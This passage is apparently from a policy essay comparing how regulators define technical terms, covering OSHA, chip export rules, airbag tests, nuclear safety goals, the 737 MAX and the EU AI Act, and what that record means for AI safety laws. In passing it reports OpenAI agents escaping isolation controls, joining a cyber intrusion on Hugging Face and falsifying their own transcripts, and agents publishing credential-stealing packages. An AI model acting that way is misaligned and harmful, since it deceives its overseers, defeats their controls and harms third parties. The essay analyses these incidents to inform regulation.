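The usable standards in data security came from enforcers who had seen the same mistakes many times. The FTC had dozens of cases and California's attorney general had hundreds of breach reports, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A state that brought one case a year against them would not match the FTC's first 50 data-security cases until the 2070s.

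However, there may be many more incidents than defendants. Detailed accounts of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI has admitted might well show which precautions keep failing. But developers' reports under SB 53 are confidential. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated yearly summaries, which will probably leave out the itemized failings that made FTC complaints useful to other companies.

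Public complaints are easier to provide. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI identifies particular failures, and the few other frontier developers have surely read it. It would give them notice in Ambro's sense even if the case ended in a vague settlement, but they would still not know which of the failures a judge would have found unlawful.

Security engineers have widely used guidance on separating networks, restricting access and keeping logs, and an attorney general could use it to explain what reasonable containment of a hacking test requires. Nobody has comparable guidance for deciding when a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Enforcement could therefore define containment duties roughly as it did duties on passwords and encryption, while leaving SB 53's most difficult phrase about as unclear as it is now.

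The four companies that signed the tobacco settlement sold nearly all the cigarettes in America, so their agreement worked almost like a rule for the industry. Because there are so few leading AI developers, a joint settlement with them could do the same if its precautions were specific enough to meet Tjoflat's objection. However, the public would have less opportunity to comment on a settlement than on a proposed regulation.

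Bonta's suit could provide the first real evidence. If it ends with an order that names precautions, researchers could compare other developers' published frameworks from before and after the order to see whether those developers adopt the same precautions without being sued. Researchers could also give lawyers and engineers at several companies the public complaints and orders, describe a dozen ways of running a dangerous test, and ask which ones the law allows. If the answers agreed even on borderline cases, California could reasonably leave containment to its enforcers. The FTC's record suggests they would agree mainly on obvious failures, so someone would still have to write a rule for the other cases.

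## How quickly and how well agencies have defined technical terms

An agency that defined technical AI safety terms would have to finish each rule before the technology changed, and then keep the rule current. Supporters of a specialist regulator expect expert staff to do this better than legislators or judges. Agencies in other fields have a mixed record, and their speed has depended more on the procedures they must follow than on their staff's expertise.

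### Seven years or one

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes federal rules on workplace hazards, has one of the slowest records. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, covers the 58 significant standards OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months from first public notice to final text, and the slowest, on scaffolding, took 19 years. The Washington Times (2012) reported that OSHA's average was about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice the Transportation Department's.

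The officials and experts whom GAO interviewed blamed procedures added since 1980, shifting priorities and strict review by courts. OSHA must show that a standard is technologically and economically feasible in every industry it affects, and its staff usually gather the evidence at workplaces whose owners have agreed to a visit. Deadlines seem to speed up the process. The nine standards for which Congress or a court set a timetable took 55 months on average, which implies about 100 months for the other 49. However, Congress also waived some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine, which may explain part of the difference.

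OSHA's quickest standard, a single rule updating exposure limits for 428 substances, took 15 months. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not shown, substance by substance, that workers faced a significant risk and that the new limits were feasible. OSHA went back to limits that mostly date from 1971. The law does not require OSHA to review old standards. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must regularly review its main air-quality limits, and officials there told GAO that this had helped them. Like OSHA, New York's DIGIT office has no timetable for reviewing its rules.

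The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, has moved much faster. On October 7, 2022, it restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded certain thresholds, including one for how fast chips exchange data with each other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia then cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second on two of its best chips and sold the modified versions in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them for its language model.

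The bureau rewrote the thresholds on October 17, 2023, 375 days after the first rule. It dropped the measure that Nvidia had designed around and relied instead on a chip's total performance and its "performance density", or computing power per unit of area. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, officials probably wanted to lower the performance threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 so that Chinese companies could not simply buy weaker chips in larger numbers. But a threshold of 1,600 alone would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and gaming chips, which nobody wanted to restrict. So under the new rule, a data-center chip scoring between 1,600 and 4,800 needs a full licence only if it is also dense enough to be a modern design. The bureau understood the loophole and found a measure that separated the dangerous chips from the harmless ones, which is what supporters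 hope an expert agency will do.

The bureau soon fell behind. In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, another chip for China that fell below the new thresholds, and the bureau did not require a licence for it until the spring of 2025. By the end of that year, trade policy mattered more than the technical definition. In August the bureau approved H20 sales on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that in December President Trump announced permission to sell China the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip.

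Regulators took three years to close another gap, which allowed companies to rent computing power they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) asked for comments on this risk. The Biden administration issued a rule to address it in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce that rule. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, a new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published. It requires a licence for chips bound for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million on the bureau's performance scale, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each.

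The bureau can act this fast mainly because Congress, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, exempted export controls from the usual requirement of public notice and comment and from the general law on judicial review of agencies. The bureau is taking comments on the November rule only after putting it into force, and Morrison Foerster calls some of its assertions about earlier data-center deals "significant but contestable". It is also unclear how much specialists contributed. A Commerce official thanked a technical advisory committee for helping to define total processing performance, in remarks that WTTL published. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule.

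### The department New York chose

DIGIT has no such exemptions, so its parent, the Department of Financial Services, is a better guide to how fast it might work. The department opened an inquiry into virtual currency in August 2013, proposed a licensing rule in July 2014, and adopted it in June 2015 after receiving more than 3,700 comments and publishing a revised draft. No statute had defined virtual currency for the department, so it wrote a broad definition covering any digital unit used as a medium of exchange or a store of value, but excluded things such as gift cards and tokens confined to a game. After public comment, the revised draft also made clear that writing software was not in itself a licensed activity.

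The department was much slower to apply the rule. It had issued only three of the licences by January 2017, and several exchanges, including Kraken, had stopped serving New Yorkers. DIGIT does not have to approve frontier models under the present act, so it cannot cause such a backlog, but it could under a law that required approval before release.

The department's cybersecurity rule is closer to DIGIT's work. The department proposed it in September 2016 and put it into force on March 1, 2017, less than six months later, though companies had up to two years to meet the harder requirements. This state financial regulator had detailed security requirements in force years before the Federal Trade Commission, which later used the rule as one of the models for its revised Safeguards Rule.

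The cybersecurity rule also had to specify which incidents a company must report. Like the RAISE Act, it gives companies 72 hours to report, and it covers events with a "reasonable likelihood of materially harming" any material part of the company's normal operations. The department had full power to define "materially" but set no numerical threshold. When it amended the rule in November 2023, six years and eight months after the rule took effect, it kept that wording and added specific events. A company must now report ransomware in a material part of its systems. It must also tell the department within 24 hours if it makes an extortion payment, which can be determined without an expert.

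DIGIT could likewise name particular events, such as an unauthorized connection to the internet, and leave "materially increased" to judgement in other cases. But banks and insurers have had years to get used to the word "materially", and the department can examine companies' records if it doubts their reading, which DIGIT cannot do.

### The crash-test dummy

An agency that replaces a vague word with a test has to defend the test in court. In July 1969 the federal car-safety agency announced that it wanted new cars to have airbags or some other "passive" protection, which works without the passenger doing anything. It issued a final rule in November 1970. To comply, a manufacturer had to crash a car at 30 miles an hour with dummies inside and keep the forces on them below set limits. Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers challenged the rule.

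The statute required safety standards to be "practicable" and "stated in objective terms". In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took "objective" to mean that repeating a test under the same conditions must give the same result, and that compliance must be measured with instruments rather than judged by opinion. The agency had conceded that its specifications for the dummy were inadequate and that differences between dummies could affect the result. It had also promised not to penalize a manufacturer whose car passed the company's test but failed the government's, if the difference was due to the dummies.

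According to *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, a later case about the same standard, the Sixth Circuit found substantial evidence for requiring passive protection but rejected the testing procedure. The test dummies were not uniform enough and did not reproduce several characteristics of the human body. The court struck down the paragraph on dummies and sent the matter back to the agency.

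A developer could make a similar complaint about tests of AI models. The same model may succeed at a hacking task on one attempt and fail on the next, and its score can depend on the tools and instructions the tester supplies. If DIGIT defined "expert-level assistance" by a score, it would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed. The RAISE Act does not require "objective terms", so a New York court would probably be more forgiving. But a developer that passed its own version of a test and failed DIGIT's would still have a good argument that the rule was arbitrary.

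In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue that this kind of judicial review led the agency, from the mid-1970s, to issue few ambitious standards and concentrate on recalls, in which it orders a manufacturer to repair cars already on the road. To win a recall case, the agency had to show that a part had failed in a significant number of cars. It did not have to predict how a new technology would perform or prove that a test was repeatable, and judges usually ruled in its favor. Mashaw and Harfst think this shift was worse for the public, because there was little evidence that recalls prevented many injuries, while standards could make every new car safer.

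Their account is a warning for AI regulation, because an agency that fears losing in court may retreat to punishing failures one at a time, which an attorney general can already do. But the *Chrysler* decision cannot explain most of the delay over airbags. The agency adopted a detailed specification for a new dummy in August 1973, eight months after it lost. Politics caused much longer delays. Congress banned devices that stopped a car from starting until its occupants had fastened their seat belts, after drivers complained about them. In June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) was still scheduling a public hearing on what to require. The Reagan administration withdrew a later version of the rule, and the Supreme Court rejected the withdrawal in 1983. Congress required airbags by statute in 1991, and the requirement covered all new cars by September 1997, 28 years after the first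 notice.

### A number for acceptable risk

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has come closest to answering how much risk is too much, the question raised by the word "material" in the AI laws. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public but does not define the phrase. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the commission began work on a statement of how safe a reactor should be. It published draft goals in February 1982, tried them out, and adopted a final policy in August 1986, more than seven years after the accident.

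The policy has two numerical objectives. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living close to it already face, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for people in the wider area. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the first limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. The objectives are clear, and they relate the risk to dangers that people already accept.

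The commission uses these numbers as goals for its own policy, not as the definition of "adequate protection". It uses them mainly to judge whether further safety rules are worth having. It normally presumes that a plant complying with its regulations provides adequate protection, and it decides harder questions case by case. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. Two years later the same court allowed it to leave the phrase without a general definition. Even a regulator with thousands of staff, decades of experience and a mature method of calculating risk left the binding term to judgement.

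The nuclear limit would not transfer easily to AI either. Suppose DIGIT treated a catastrophic risk as immaterial if it added no more than 0.1% to New Yorkers' risk of accidental death. At the 1986 rate, about 10,000 of the state's roughly 20 million people would die in accidents each year, so the limit would be 10 expected deaths a year. A model with a one-in-five chance each year of killing 50 people would be just within the limit, yet hardly anyone would call that risk immaterial. The nuclear limit applies to a few thousand people around each plant, so someone would have to choose a new number for a risk spread over a whole state.

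### When the company applies the definition

Federal aviation regulations require that any system failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely be "extremely improbable". In 1988 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised manufacturers that this meant about one failure in a billion flight hours. Less serious failures may happen more often, so how often a failure is allowed to happen depends on how the manufacturer classifies it. The FAA has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees, because they know the aircraft best and the agency could not afford to hire enough engineers to replace them.

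Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize and counteract an unwanted activation within about four seconds. It therefore rated such a failure in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic". Major failures are allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

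The FAA's definition was sound. The error was an assumption about pilots that the company made and the agency did not adequately check. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was similar in one respect, since OpenAI's own experts judged the model's autonomy. An official definition of long-range autonomy would have helped much less if OpenAI had still chosen the tests and reported only the result.

Delegation does not always fail. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees while flying became very safe, and Congress responded to the crashes by tightening the system rather than abolishing it. The FAA could also have inspected Boeing's data whenever it chose, whereas DIGIT could not inspect a developer's. Regular access also helps in mine safety, where federal inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year. Officials told GAO that what the inspectors learn makes standards easier to write.

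### Europe's "serious incident"

The European Union offers the nearest comparison for AI itself. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied a year later. The European Commission, which enforces those duties, published guidelines in July 2025, less than a year after the Act came into force and about two weeks before the duties applied. The guidelines gave developers a rough but usable numerical test, under which a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, images or video.

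"Serious incident" was harder. The act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, legislators wrote the definition for "AI systems", meaning products with a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

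- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI) applied this list to the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the EU's sense, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious violation of rights. That leaves only harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition would not cover the intrusion. Officials in California concluded much the same about their own law.

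The Commission's guidelines support the opposite reading. They extend the term to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as examples. LawAI takes the prefix "self" to suggest that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. This inference is not conclusive, because a model that copies out its own weights still breaches its developer's security rather than a third party's. The Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which OpenAI has signed, gives better support. It calls for a report when a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, and it lists hacking by models among the risks that developers must manage. LawAI adds that EU courts interpret laws in light of their purpose, and that this duty is meant to inform the regulator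 of dangers it cannot see for itself.

LawAI then asks whether the breach was serious and considers several facts relevant: about 1,200 agents were involved, about 700 of them joined the attack, they got around controls meant to isolate them, and some falsified their own transcripts. These facts are evidence of how badly OpenAI had lost control, which is arguably what an AI regulator most needs to know, but they don't measure the damage to Hugging Face.

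Another difficulty is that the act mainly covers models on the EU market, and an unreleased model carried out most of the intrusion. LawAI responds by pointing to the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, 2026, during the incident. Once one marketed model is involved, a useful report has to cover the other models too. If only the internal model had taken part, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker. MLex (2026) reports a related debate among European lawmakers and lawyers over an exemption for research and testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test.

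The Commission's method was quick because it did not require reopening the act, but it has less force than a rule. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and a developer could argue that the Commission has added a category that legislators left out. The Commission also did not explain the term at its next opportunity, the draft guidance on serious incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) dates the Commission's draft guidance to September 26, 2025, and Freshfields notes that it covers only high-risk systems and leaves out the separate duty on the most capable models.

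OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but the guidelines may not be the reason, since the company also disclosed the intrusion to the public and to California officials. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the explanation, and wants the Commission to amend its guidelines to cover attacks by models and some near misses.

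### Where agencies did well

| Agency and term | Time to a first definition | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, workplace standards | 93 months on average | Many early standards never updated |
| Export bureau, restricted AI chips | Not comparable | Thresholds rewritten after a year; rental gap closed after three |
| Car-safety agency, passive protection | 16 months from first notice | Court rejected the dummy; agency replaced it in eight months |
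| Nuclear commission, acceptable risk | More than 7 years after Three Mile Island | Statutory phrase still without a number |
| New York's financial regulator, reportable cyber events | Under 6 months from proposal | New events added after almost 7 years |
| European Commission, serious incident | Under a year after the act came into force | Non-binding; LawAI has asked for an amendment |

Agencies produced sound definitions fastest when defining something a company could measure or observe, such as a chip's performance or a ransom payment. Expertise clearly helped with these definitions, and being exempt from ordinary procedure helped at least as much. None of these agencies turned a word like "material" or "adequate" into a binding number for how much risk the public must accept. An expert office in California could therefore probably settle what counts as a deceptive technique within a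 year or two, but might never settle how much extra catastrophic risk is "material".

These cases are well known, and agencies' failures attract more study than their routine successes, so the cases cannot show how often agencies get definitions right. They do suggest how to draft a law that an agency can keep current. California may soon try to do so, because an executive order directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend a new definition of "critical safety incident". LawAI recommends that the legislature replace the test of materially increased risk with a list of events, such as a model evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm follows. The Office of Emergency Services could then add more events by regulation. Agencies have done this kind of defining well, but the office would need staff who could recognize a new kind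 of incident.

The best test would be to measure how often developers had already told a regulator about incidents that became public through victims, researchers or leaks. Of the three OpenAI incidents that LawAI discusses, the company is known to have reported one to the AI Office. If DIGIT adopts a rule in 2027 and the share reported in New York rises well above California's, that would be good evidence that an agency's definition makes a difference. Both states keep individual reports confidential, so their offices would first have to agree to confirm which of the publicly known incidents developers had reported, and when.
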